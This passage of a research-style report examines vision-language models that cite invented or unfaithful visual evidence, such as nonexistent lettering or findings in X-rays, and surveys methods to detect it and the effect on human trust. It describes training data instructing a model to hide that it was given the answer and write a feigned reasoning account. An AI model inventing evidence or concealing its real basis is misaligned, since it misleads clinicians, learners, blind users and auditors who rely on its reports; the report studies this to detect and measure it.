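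This is strong evidence that rewards affect the quality of visual evidence, but a crop always shows a real part of the image, so a bad crop is more like a wrong citation than an invented road sign. The small effect of wrong crops is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because the model still had the full image and could have found the detail there. To test the explanation properly for invented evidence, researchers would need to reward true sentences and then count the false ones that still accompany correct answers.

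Other results in medicine support this. Zafar and colleagues found that rewarding a small VLM for correct answers to questions with images made its answers change less when the image was changed. For radiology reports, the training text seems to matter more than the reward. When comparisons with earlier scans were deleted from that text and a model was retrained on it, such comparisons almost disappeared from the model's reports. Of all the cases, this one shows a cause most clearly.

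Some training text teaches rationalisation directly. *ThinkMorph* (2025) includes a prompt for generating sample explanations of visual search problems. Another model receives each problem with the right answer and must write as if it had worked out the answer independently: "Do not reveal or hint that you were given the right answer". It must also include details visible in the image, so the samples may be well grounded. But a model trained on them learns to imitate accounts of a process that never took place. This one dataset doesn't show how common the practice is.

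Models can invent evidence even without being rewarded for their answers. The 2016 bird system that was given only the species name, for example, invented a red spot after learning to imitate people's descriptions. Rewards better explain why the problem persists, since correcting a false description doesn't increase the reward for a right answer.

### Similar errors in people

People can also give sincere but false reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour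 using general beliefs about what would be a sensible reason for it, rather than direct knowledge of its cause.

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) found a more striking example, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified their choice with features of the face they had rejected. One participant mentioned liking earrings, though the face they had chosen had none.

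In both studies, as in the VLM cases, a fluent explanation came from something other than the cause of the choice. The stocking study is closer to invented evidence, because any difference in quality that shoppers reported didn't exist. The earrings were visible in the photograph the participant was holding, so that explanation was grounded but unfaithful. But an explanation that cites nonexistent lettering on a bus stop is ungrounded, whatever role the lettering played in the answer.

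The comparison is also limited as an explanation of why models invent evidence. Johansson's participants gave false reasons after someone had secretly switched the evidence, whereas Gemini had the same photograph throughout. The participants had also chosen before explaining, so their reasons couldn't have affected their choices, but a VLM that writes its reasoning first may base its answer on a detail it has just invented.

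## Methods for detecting invented evidence

Nisbett and Wilson had laid out identical stockings, so they knew that any difference a shopper reported wasn't there. Someone reading a VLM's explanation usually doesn't know beforehand whether the evidence it cites is in the image. Researchers have tried four ways to check explanations: having people compare them with the image, having a second model do the same, looking for warning signs in the first model's internal activity, and running the first model again to see what changes.

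### Human audits and AI-generated faces

In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) found no invented evidence in a human audit of VLM explanations. They tested six VLMs on telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, and chose five of each for the audit. Each model judged each of these ten portraits five times and gave its reasons, which one researcher compared with the portraits.

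The researcher labelled a correct answer "Correct + Reasonable" if its reasons cited real features of the portrait, and "Hallucination" if they cited features that were absent or wrong. The researcher counted 48 answers per model rather than 50 because Gemini 3's safety filter blocked one of the real photographs.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a hallucinated reason |
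|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 | 37 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 37 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 17 | 0 |
| Seed 1.6 | 29 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 20 | 0 |

Unlike most studies of VLM explanations, this one reports the rate of invented evidence among correct answers, which was 0 out of 207. If those were 207 independent cases, the true rate would very probably be below 1.5%. But they involve only ten portraits, and a model tends to give similar reasons each time it sees the same one. The researchers also set the Gemini models to make their output as consistent as possible, so repeating a question added little information. If we instead treat each portrait as one independent case, the result is compatible with a model inventing evidence for up to about a quarter of portraits.

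Many of the reasons were also hard to refute. GPT-5.2 cited unusual object geometry, unnatural texture and blurred backgrounds. An auditor can easily check whether a bus stop has Cyrillic lettering, but would find it much harder to show that someone's skin does not look unnatural, especially if they know the picture is computer-generated. Real portraits often have blurred backgrounds too, so that claim could be true and still be poor evidence of a fake.

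The "Hallucination" label applied only to correct answers, so the count also left out wrong answers, including those where an invention would be easiest to prove. If a model calls a real photograph fake because a generator has distorted the ear, the claim must be false, since no generator was involved. Salamon and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the wrong answers as coherent, but coherent reasoning is not necessarily grounded in the image.

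Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that using a single auditor risks confirmation bias, and suggest that studio-style portraits may not trigger hallucinations. They also conclude that the models engage in genuine forensic reasoning, but the audit can't establish this. The auditor compared the explanations with the portraits, not with the process that produced the answers, so every stated reason could be true of the portrait without having affected any answer.

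A better audit would use several people who don't know which portraits are fake, and would mix in explanations written for other portraits. If the auditors also accepted the mismatched explanations, the claims would be too vague to test. Comparing the auditors' answers would show how often they disagree. When Jin and colleagues had additional physicians grade GPT-4V's image descriptions, agreement was only moderate.

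### Other tests of explained forgery detection

*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja et al., 2026) used a more objective standard. Its dataset contains about 530,000 images edited or generated by AI models and 470,000 real ones. A model wrote the reference explanation for a fake using the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the visible differences. If the edit changed a hat and a tested model cites the shadow under a chair, the reference shows that the tested model missed the edit.

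EvidenceScore runs from 0 to 1. To compute it, a small language model extracts the evidence from the tested explanation and from the reference, then checks how much of the evidence in each is supported by the other. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 75 out of 100 for detecting fakes but an EvidenceScore of only 0.17. A small open model that the researchers trained on the collection had an F1 of 96 and an EvidenceScore of 0.36. When five people independently explained the same ten images, their explanations scored 0.44 against one another.

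These results suggest that a model can detect forgeries much better than it can identify the evidence for them. They don't measure how often models invent evidence, because the software compares two texts, as GeoRC's judge does, and the published averages combine right and wrong answers. The human score also shows that people often choose different evidence for the same conclusion.

People also readily give visual reasons. For *FakeBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 34 people to judge images from a set of 400, half of them AI-generated. For each judgement, they had to choose at least one of 14 reasons, such as texture, edges or reflections, or "intuition" if none of them applied. They were right 74.5% of the time, and "intuition" made up only 0.42% of the reasons they chose for correct answers.

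If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, about a third of their correct answers were lucky guesses, yet they almost always gave a visual reason. The true share is uncertain because some of their mistakes probably came from misleading clues rather than guesses. Still, the result suggests that for almost any picture, at least one item on a list of general flaws will seem to fit.

FakeBench also includes a prompt in which a model is told that an image is fake and asked to explain why, so any explanation it gives is a rationalisation. GPT-4V drafted the benchmark's reference explanations in the same way. Human experts then removed claims that conflicted with what they saw and added flaws that GPT-4V had missed.

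### Judge models

A judge model can check far more explanations than people can. Uppaal and colleagues compared a judge with four detectors that need less computation, using sentences that ThinkLite-VL, the small model from their other tests, wrote while answering questions from MMEvalPro. Three detectors looked for patterns in ThinkLite-VL's internal activity, and the fourth asked the model to check its own work.

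| Detector | F1 for ungrounded sentences | F1 for grounded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (internal activity) | 8.9 | 67.5 |
| HaloScope (internal activity) | 14.9 | 91.5 |
| SAPLMA (internal activity) | 25.4 | 74.9 |
| ThinkLite-VL checking itself | 30.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 97.8 | 98.6 |

The lower-compute detectors' scores look even worse when compared with flagging every sentence. If about 13% of the sentences were ungrounded, as in ThinkLite-VL's reasoning chains on the same benchmark, flagging them all would give an F1 of about 24 for ungrounded sentences. Two of the four detectors scored well below that, and SAPLMA scored barely above it.

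Claude 3.7's score is probably too high, because the correct labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model from the same company. If both models fail to detect that an object is missing, this counts as a success in the table. In the separate comparison with human annotators, both models' counts of ungrounded steps agreed only moderately with the annotators' counts. That comparison used a different measure, but it suggests that the two models may agree with each other much more than with people.

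The comparison may also be unfair to detectors that need training. The researchers had few long reasoning chains, so they trained these detectors on the first one or two steps. When they trained a simple classifier on early steps and tested it on later ones, its performance fell by about ten points. A detector trained on more varied chains might do better.

### Rewriting ungrounded sentences

Uppaal and colleagues also used the judge to correct explanations as a model writes them:

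1. The VLM writes its reasoning chain, and the judge looks for the first ungrounded perception step.
2. The VLM receives the chain up to that point, with an instruction to describe the image again.
3. If the judge rejects the new sentence, the VLM tries again, up to three times in total.
4. The VLM continues its reasoning from the new sentence, and the judge checks the rest in the same way.

On MMVP, the smallest of the three tests, the method reduced ThinkLite-VL's share of ungrounded perception steps from 8.4% to 1.7%, and its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.7%. On the two larger tests, the share of ungrounded steps fell by about 64%, and accuracy rose by four points on one and nine on the other. OpenVLThinker's share of ungrounded steps on MMVP fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

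The choice of judge made a large difference. When ThinkLite-VL judged its own sentences on MMVP, the rate fell only to 6.5%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger open model, as the judge, the rate fell to 2.1%, nearly as low as with Claude 3.7. However, accuracy also fell, to 32.0%.

The judge triggered 5,532 rewrites, and in 2,217 cases (40%) it still rejected the sentence after three tries. The procedure keeps the last attempt anyway, so readers see the rejected sentences. Deleting these sentences or marking them as doubtful would be more useful.

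The measured improvement has the same weakness as the detector comparison, since Claude 3.7 selected the sentences to rewrite and Claude 4 scored the results. An invention that both models miss would survive the rewriting and count as grounded. Rewriting also does not make the explanation faithful. Suppose a VLM recognises Ukraine from the landscape but cites invented lettering. A judge could make it cite a real fence instead, but the accurate new explanation would still omit the landscape, which was the real reason for the answer.

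### Detecting invented objects from internal activity

A judge gives its own reading of the picture. Other methods examine the original model's internal activity for signs that it had little visual basis for what it wrote. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by calculating two scores for each object the model mentions.

Visual Evidence = (how well the object fits the context) × (strength of the evidence for that object in the image)

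Visual Reliance = support from the image ÷ (support from the image + support from the text so far)

VisER measures the visual evidence for an object by taking the model's internal state for each piece of the image and calculating which words that state would predict. If no piece strongly predicts "ski", the visual evidence for a ski is weak. VisER also measures support from the text, based on how similar the object's name is to words the model has already written. A low weighted average of the two scores suggests that the model invented the object.

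The Visual Evidence and Visual Reliance scores detect different errors. In one example, a model invented toothbrushes in a photograph of a bathroom. Toothbrushes fit the scene, so Visual Evidence could be fairly high, but Visual Reliance was low because the image contributed little to the mention. In another example, a model mentioned a ski in describing an image of someone on a skateboard. Visual Reliance was high because the person's movement and what looked like poles supported the mention, but nothing in the image looked specifically like a ski.

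Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen real object a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing gives 50%. On MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs with lists of the objects in each, VisER averaged 84.9% across four older VLMs, compared with 81.3% for the best earlier method.

This success depends only partly on the picture. When the researchers replaced each photograph with a blank image and scored the same objects, VisER's AUROC for one model fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, still well above chance. Perhaps some objects are more likely than others to be invented, and the text alone is enough to identify them.

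### False alarms

The researchers also compared VisER with a much simpler check, which asks the VLM whether each object it mentioned is in the image. They used 2,495 real objects and 2,495 invented ones, all mentioned by LLaVA-1.5-7B. VisER classified 78.7% correctly and the direct question 67.8%. The published figures imply quite different patterns of error:

| Method | Invented objects flagged (%) | Real objects flagged by mistake (%) |
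|---|---|---|
| VisER | 82 | 25 |
| Asking the VLM about each object | 39 | 3 |

Inventions are rarer than this in ordinary use, so false alarms matter more. Suppose a model mentions 100 objects, ten of them invented. VisER would flag eight of the inventions and about 22 real objects, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The direct question would flag only four of the inventions, but also only about three real objects. A stricter threshold would reduce VisER's false alarms but miss more inventions. A doctor checking a report might prefer to catch as many inventions as possible, while a casual user might soon ignore a tool whose warnings are usually wrong.

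VisER checks only whether objects are present, so it would not detect a false colour, a wrong count or an invented red spot on a woodpecker's head. It also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide for their main models.

*ReXTrust* (2024) uses the report-writing model's internal activity to detect false findings in AI-generated radiology reports, which are closer to the evidence that matters in practice. Its detector had an AUROC of 87.5% for all findings and 89.6% for clinically significant ones. Unlike VisER, it learns from examples already labelled true or false. It could therefore inherit errors in the labels, and a different report-writing model would probably need a new detector.

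### Attention as a warning sign

Some detectors measure how much a model attends to the image when it writes each word. However, *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that the amount of attention was similar for real and invented objects in the layers where attention to the image was strongest. In both cases, the model focused on particular regions. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) found that attention was concentrated for real objects but scattered across unrelated regions for invented ones. The two findings agree that the total amount of attention isn't enough to detect invented objects, but they conflict on whether models focus on particular regions when they invent an object.

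LookBack, from Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LookBack*, combines attention with the model's confidence. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the method scores every token in each one:

Token score = log(probability of the token) + α × log(share of attention on the image)

The setting α controls how strongly attention to the image affects the score. A token that the model rates as very likely but generates with little attention to the image gets a lower score. The score for the whole response is a weighted average of its token scores, with more weight on tokens generated with more attention to the image. The method picks the response with the highest score.

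Choosing responses with LookBack gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an average score of 69.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 67.0 for choosing at random and 68.2 for the best alternative. When LookBack and a confidence measure chose different image descriptions, people preferred LookBack's choice 50.3% of the time and the confidence measure's choice 35.0% of the time.

LookBack helps choose a better response, but it doesn't identify false claims. If every response cites the same invented road sign, the method will still choose one of them. Cho and colleagues note that a model can attend strongly to the image and still be wrong, and that the method's remaining errors mostly involve comparisons and relations between objects.

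### Probing for answers that ignore the image

VisER and ReXTrust test groundedness, but *Mirage Probes* tries to detect whether a model relied on the image at all, which is closer to faithfulness. The researchers gave models the same question with and without the image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage-like" if it said it couldn't answer without the image. They left out ambiguous cases, such as when the model answered confidently both times but gave different answers.

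They then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity when it had the image. A probe could succeed by recognising only the topic of a question, so they reworded each question four times and looked for questions where some wordings led to mirage-like responses and others did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels.

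| Method | Accuracy for Ovis2.5-2B (%) | Accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the response text | 64.9 | 52.2 |
| Probe of activity with the image | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Probe of the difference between activity with and without the image | 91.8 | 77.4 |

(Guessing would give 50%. These results combine three benchmarks and use the model's main stream of internal activity.)

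The probes that used only activity recorded with the image present did seven to nine points better than a classifier given only the response. They evidently detected something beyond word choice, but the advantage is too small to make them reliable for individual answers.

The much higher accuracy in the last row may partly reflect how the researchers defined the labels. A mirage-like response must be similar with and without the image, while the other label requires the model to say that the image is missing. If the activity without the image came from the model processing that refusal, the probe may have just learned to recognise a refusal.

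The labels also measure faithfulness imperfectly, since a model may use an image it didn't need. The paper describes its evidence as correlational. Altering the internal activity and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test. The paper also proposes that a model sometimes produces mirage-like responses by answering from the text alone and sometimes by forming a false internal representation of an image. If so, one probe may not detect both equally well.

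### Repeated sampling

Users of a closed model can't inspect its internal activity, but they can run it more than once. *RadFlag* (Zhang et al., 2024) uses repeated sampling to find false statements in radiology reports. The method generates several reports for the same scan with some randomness and flags statements that the other versions don't support. Users need to control only the temperature, the setting that determines how much the output varies. Zhang and colleagues report high precision both for individual sentences and for whole reports.

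Repeated sampling works best on inventions that appear by chance in only a few of a model's reports. Suppose a tool generates ten extra reports on a scan and flags any finding that appears in fewer than half of them. If the model invents a small effusion in 20% of its reports on that scan, the tool will flag it about 97% of the time. If the model invents the effusion in 90%, the tool will almost never flag it.

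Repeated sampling can miss inventions that come from a language prior, because the model may repeat them consistently. A model that has learned to describe pneumothoraces as "unchanged" could do so in nearly every version of a report, even though it never received an earlier scan. Repeated sampling can also flag real but subtle findings as false, because a model may detect them only occasionally. Consistency across samples is therefore only indirect evidence that a statement is grounded. *CheXPoT* (2026) instead checks finished reports against the scan and corrects the errors it finds.

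### Checking at run time whether the image matters

A user or developer can also apply the image-removal test to a single answer by asking the same question again without the image and comparing the two responses. This requires at least one extra run of the model while someone is waiting for the answer.

The check should compare the model's written responses rather than its confidence scores. Cho and colleagues had two VLMs write 25 responses to each question or captioning request, then ranked the responses by the model's confidence in its own words, once with the image and once without it. The same response came first both times in 36% to 64% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 4% by chance. A high confidence score is therefore weak evidence that a response fits the image.

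The rule in *Mirage Probes* measures how many words two responses share, which can miss a contradiction between them. "The heart is enlarged" and "The heart is not enlarged" have a similarity of 0.89, above the paper's threshold of 0.7. The rule also requires the same final answer, which would catch this reversal if the question were about the heart, but not if the sentence were only a supporting observation. A judge model could compare the claims themselves.

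Such a check might also produce too many warnings. Excluding ambiguous cases, 2,969 examples from VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, were mirage-like under this rule and 239 were not. Including the ambiguous cases would lower the mirage-like share, but a warning on most answers would do little to help users choose which ones to check. Many of the flagged answers could also be right and come with accurate descriptions.

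A model may refuse to answer without an image. Replacing the image with a different one avoids this problem, but the right answer may be the same for both images, and an automatic check usually can't select a replacement that should change the answer.

### Hiding the evidence that a model cites

Removing the whole image tests whether the model used any of it. Someone can test a particular reason by hiding only the evidence the model cites for it. For the bus stop in Ukraine, this would mean covering the part of the image where Gemini 2.5 Pro reported Cyrillic lettering, then asking again for the country and the evidence.

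| Result after covering the bus stop | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Gemini still reports the lettering | The claim did not come from that part of the photograph |
| The lettering disappears from the explanation, but the answer is still Ukraine | The lettering was unnecessary for the answer |
| The answer changes | Something in the covered area affected the answer |

None of these results is conclusive. As with recolouring the grebe's eye, an unchanged answer doesn't rule out an influence. If the answer changes, the cause might be the design of the bus stop rather than the supposed lettering. The cover can also reveal information, as in the earlier experiment where models recognised objects from their blacked-out shapes. Repeating the test with several kinds of cover, and with unrelated areas covered, would make the result more convincing.

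In the study of AI-generated faces, Salamon and colleagues applied this method to the small sparkle logo on images from Gemini's website. Cropping out the logo reduced Gemini's detection of these images from 100% to 90%, so the logo probably affected some of its answers. If Gemini had explained those answers by citing only skin texture, the explanation would have been incomplete and might have been unfaithful, even if it described the texture accurately. The audit couldn't detect this, because it checked only whether the stated reasons fitted the portrait, and its AI-generated portraits didn't have the logo.

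The methods differ in what they require and in what they can establish:

| Method | What it needs | Tests grounding? | Tests faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human audit | The image and someone qualified to interpret it | Yes | No |
| Judge model | The image and a strong second model | Yes, but the judge can be wrong | No |
| VisER | The model's internal activity | Only whether objects are present | No |
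| *ReXTrust* | Internal activity and labelled findings for training | Yes, for radiology reports | No |
| LookBack | Attention weights and several responses | Indirectly, by ranking whole responses | No |
| *Mirage Probes* | Internal activity and labelled examples | No | Indirectly, by predicting reliance on the image |
| RadFlag | Several reports on the same scan | Indirectly, through consistency | No |
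| Image removal or swap | At least one extra run | No | Partly: whether the output depends on the image |
| Hiding the cited evidence | An edited image and at least one extra run | Partly | Yes, but other evidence can hide an effect |

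## How much an explanation should add to trust in an answer

Someone who finds an invented detail with one of these methods still has to decide whether to believe the answer, and that decision depends partly on why they wanted an explanation. A doctor may want to check a single diagnosis, a student may want to learn how to make the diagnosis, and a hospital may read hundreds of explanations to find out how a model works before relying on it.

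### Checking, learning and auditing

Even when a model's answer is correct, its explanation can misdescribe the image, be incomplete, or have nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. How much harm this does depends on what the explanation is used for.

| Use | Some evidence is invented | The evidence is real but did not produce the answer | Some evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
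| Checking this answer | Gives false support, or a misleading reason for doubt | Little harm | Little harm if the rest is sufficient |
| Learning to make the judgement | Teaches people to see things that aren't there | Little harm | Limits what people can learn |
| Auditing the model | Reveals a fault, but not necessarily how the model reached the answer | Misleads the auditor about the cause | May hide the cause |

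People can use an explanation to decide where to look when checking an answer. Few could recognise Ukraine from the landscape in the street scene, but anyone can check the bus stop for Cyrillic lettering. Real lettering would have been good evidence even if Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't used it to reach its answer. Because there is none, people who check will start to doubt a correct answer, and those who don't will take the claimed lettering as confirmation.

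Invented evidence probably does the most harm to learners. An explanation that invents Cyrillic lettering can still teach the true rule that such lettering narrows down the possible countries. But a medical student also has to learn what a small pleural effusion looks like, and can't learn that from a scan without one. If a model reports an effusion on such a scan, the student may learn to see effusions in ordinary shadows, and a correct diagnosis will make the lesson more convincing.

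Auditors need to know what produced the answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates this with a model that says yes to any question about prime numbers. One of its reasoning chains (also called chains of thought, or CoT) gives 6 and 5 as the two smallest primes and still ends in "yes". An auditor who noticed only this mistake would conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic and miss the habit that determines its answers.

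METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It argues that most safety analyses may not need reasoning chains to be faithful in every case. It suggests treating a chain as a scratchpad that helps the model with tasks that need planning or memory, and studying how the model uses it.

The argument is strongest when a model needs the scratchpad, as it may for a chart question with several steps. It is much weaker for the intuitive judgements defined at the start, which a model can make without writing anything. A model that can name a grebe at once doesn't need to reason about the colour of the bird's eye, so what it writes about the eye may reveal little about how it chose the name.

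### Updating on a grounded or ungrounded chain

Figures from Uppaal and colleagues show how much a false description should matter to someone checking an answer. A judge model labelled each reasoning chain as grounded or ungrounded. Out of every 1,000 responses, about 805 had the right answer. About 833 had a grounded chain, and 727 of those (87%) were right. Another 166 had an ungrounded chain, and 78 of those (47%) were right.

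Before checking the chain, a reader should therefore be about 80% confident in the answer. That confidence should rise by about seven points if every description matches the image, and fall by about 33 points if any description doesn't. An unchecked explanation should leave confidence at 80%, however detailed it is, because every response in the sample included an explanation.

The same calculation in terms of odds makes it possible to try other starting points:

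Odds after checking = odds before checking × (share of right answers with this result ÷ share of wrong answers with this result)

The odds before checking are 80.5 to 19.4, or about 4.1 to 1. Grounded chains accompanied 90.3% of the right answers and 54.6% of the wrong ones, so a grounded chain multiplies the odds by 1.65. Ungrounded chains accompanied 9.7% of the right answers and 45.4% of the wrong ones, so an ungrounded chain multiplies them by 0.21. If the same ratios applied to a weaker and a stronger model, the results would be:

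| Model's accuracy (%) | Chance the answer is right if the chain is grounded (%) | Chance the answer is right if the chain is ungrounded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 18 |
| 80.5 | 87 | 47 |
| 95 | 97 | 80 |

The ratios probably don't transfer this neatly, because they come from one setting and average over all kinds of error. A wrong count in answer to a counting question should lower confidence much more than a wrong colour in the background.

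The ratios can be very different for charts. In the chart study described earlier, 87.1% of the correct responses contained an unsupported claim. Even if every wrong response had contained one too, finding such a claim would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by only 0.87, so someone who was 80.5% confident should still be about 78% confident. An unsupported claim is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong, although the lack of support is still a good reason not to repeat the claim.

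The update also requires a reader who can check the explanation against the image. If a reader notices only half of the ungrounded chains, the other half will pass inspection, and the answers whose chains pass will be right about 84% of the time instead of 87%. A reader who can't detect any false descriptions learns nothing from the inspection. Someone who can check everything may be able to answer the question without the model. Explanations help most when checking the evidence is easier than finding the answer, as when working out where a photo was taken.

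### People who cannot see the image

Blind people who ask a VLM about a photograph can't make this check themselves. A study by He and colleagues tested whether automatic scores could do part of it for them. The first score uses GPT-4o to turn an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, then answer them. The second hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, then uses a language model to estimate how strongly the explanation supports each one.

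Visual Fidelity = (details that GPT-4o confirms) ÷ (all details checked)

Contrastiveness = (support for the model's answer) ÷ (total support for all the possible answers)

Visual Fidelity is meant to detect false details, and Contrastiveness to detect missing ones. The explanation for the "noon" photograph scored 0.50 for Visual Fidelity. It never gave the time on the clock, so it supported "afternoon" at 0.72 as well as "noon" at 0.98, and its Contrastiveness was only 0.57. On three older measures that use only the text, the same explanation scored between 0.88 and 1.00.

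In the main experiment, participants saw a question, a VLM's answer and its explanation, but not the image. They judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure. Some also saw one or both scores, or their product. Each version of the experiment had 30 participants and 300 judgements for each of two question sets. One set came from a benchmark about everyday photographs, and the other from questions blind people had asked about their own pictures.

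Showing participants the product of the scores worked best. On the everyday photographs, it raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone. Their rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points, and their rate of rejecting right ones fell by 5.3. Scores chosen at random didn't help as much, so the benefit didn't come merely from seeing a number. Results for the blind users' questions followed a similar pattern.

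Either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about two to four points. This is not surprising for Visual Fidelity, the share of true details in an explanation, because it was a weak guide to whether the answer was right. When GPT-4o answered the questions about everyday photographs, its average Visual Fidelity was only 0.085 higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

People may also have treated the scores as a general measure of confidence. When the researchers gave the same numbers a different name, such as "AI confidence", participants did about equally well. Describing which details had passed or failed the check sometimes worked better than showing a number, but describing which other answers the explanation supported made people less accurate.

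The study leaves some doubt about how well this would work in practice. The accuracy figures exclude people who said they were unsure, and the participants were recruited online rather than from among blind users. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done just as well with only the answer and a score. Users would also have to trust the checker. Experts found that 95% of its answers about the details were correct, but if an explanation has eight details and the errors are independent, the checker would get at least one detail wrong in about a third of explanations.

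### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Clinicians may believe a poor explanation even when they can see the image. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers selected the cases so that the suggestion was right 70% of the time.

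Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a written explanation, 20 with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the system, and 20 with both. The system chose its finding before it wrote the explanation, so the written explanations were rationalisations. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. They were most at risk when a wrong suggestion came with one of the better explanations, and were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than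 if they had seen no explanation.

The cases closest to this report's subject are those where the suggestion was right but the explanation was in the worse half. Heat maps whose quality didn't match the suggestion's lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation, though this figure also includes wrong suggestions with good explanations. When the suggestion was right and the explanation was poor, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with text and heat maps together.

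The apparent advantage for text probably came from the same tendency to agree. People who accept suggestions despite poor explanations will do well whenever the suggestions happen to be right. Kayser and colleagues found that participants agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Poor explanations were much more common with wrong suggestions, so they should have been a useful warning, but people who read only the text made little use of it.

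Participants liked the written explanations best. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. People's own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

The study has two limits here. A low rating could mean that an explanation invented a finding, misread a real one or contained little correct information, so the results don't separate invented findings from other faults. The system was also much simpler than current VLMs, whose explanations may be more accurate but are likely to be more persuasive.

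### Colours missing from the input

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people discover what a system can't do, a simple form of auditing. They gave small question-answering systems pictures in either colour or greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour and didn't know that the systems sometimes received them in greyscale. Half saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw explanations. For each of 32 examples, participants rated the system's overall competence and specific abilities, including whether it recognised colours.

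Some explanations for greyscale pictures cited colours. One system reported "a large yellow shiny cylinder" in a scene it had received without colour. Another explanation, for a photograph of a garden-like scene, mentioned green trees. If the trees are green in the colour version, a participant would think the claim was grounded, even though the system had invented it. Checking an explanation against the original picture can therefore miss an invention if the system received a different version.

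The researchers expected explanations to reveal the problem by lowering the ratings for colour recognition. Instead, explanations generally raised people's ratings of the systems' competence, whether or not the systems performed well. Sieker and colleagues cite a similar result from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who highlighted words in a text to explain an AI system's recommendations. The highlighting made people more likely to accept the recommendations, including the wrong ones.

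Participants in the experiment saw a mixture of systems and of colour and greyscale examples, so they couldn't learn over time that one system was colour-blind. An auditor who could examine 50 greyscale examples together might well notice the problem. All the greyscale examples had wrong answers, because the researchers chose only pictures that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. The study therefore shows that invented evidence can make a failing system look competent, but it doesn't measure how people respond to invented evidence when the answer is right.

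### The argument from track record

These results support ignoring a model's explanation and basing trust on how often the model has been right. People already trust experts on this basis. A GeoGuessr champion who can't explain a guess is still worth believing, because hundreds of their earlier guesses were close. The game shows the true location after each round, so the champion's record doesn't depend on their explanations.

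The argument becomes stronger as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, a grounded chain raises confidence in its answer by only about two percentage points, by the ratios above. Explanations also take time to read. In the X-ray study, participants spent an average of 42.8 seconds on each case with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds without one, with no overall gain in accuracy.

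But a track record gives the same number for every answer, while a checked explanation can help identify the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose someone has 1,000 responses like those in the sample from Uppaal and colleagues, and has time to look closely at 166. Choosing the responses with ungrounded chains would find 88 of the 194 wrong answers, compared with about 32 if they chose at random. The other 78 responses they examined would be right, and 106 wrong answers would remain among the grounded chains. Checking explanations can therefore help them decide which answers to re-examine, but they still need to know the model's accuracy.

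### Cases unlike the record

A track record is also only reliable to the extent that past cases resemble the present one. In the tests of rare anatomy, models averaged 71% on typical images and 28% on rare ones. If one patient in a hundred had rare anatomy, overall accuracy would be about 70.6%, barely lower than for typical images alone. A doctor who relied on that figure for the patient with rare anatomy would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy.

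A good track record can also lead people to trust a model too much. GPT-5's cautious answers to the two-option clinical questions were usually right for patients with rare anatomy and usually wrong for the others. A specialist clinic might reasonably have trusted it after a long run of correct answers, but a general hospital that relied on the clinic's experience would have received mostly wrong answers.

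Some records of accuracy also reflect a skill that the task doesn't require. Cohere Labs Community argues that a model that is equally accurate with the right image, a blank one and a shuffled one is exploiting shortcuts in the text. Real cases may not offer those shortcuts.

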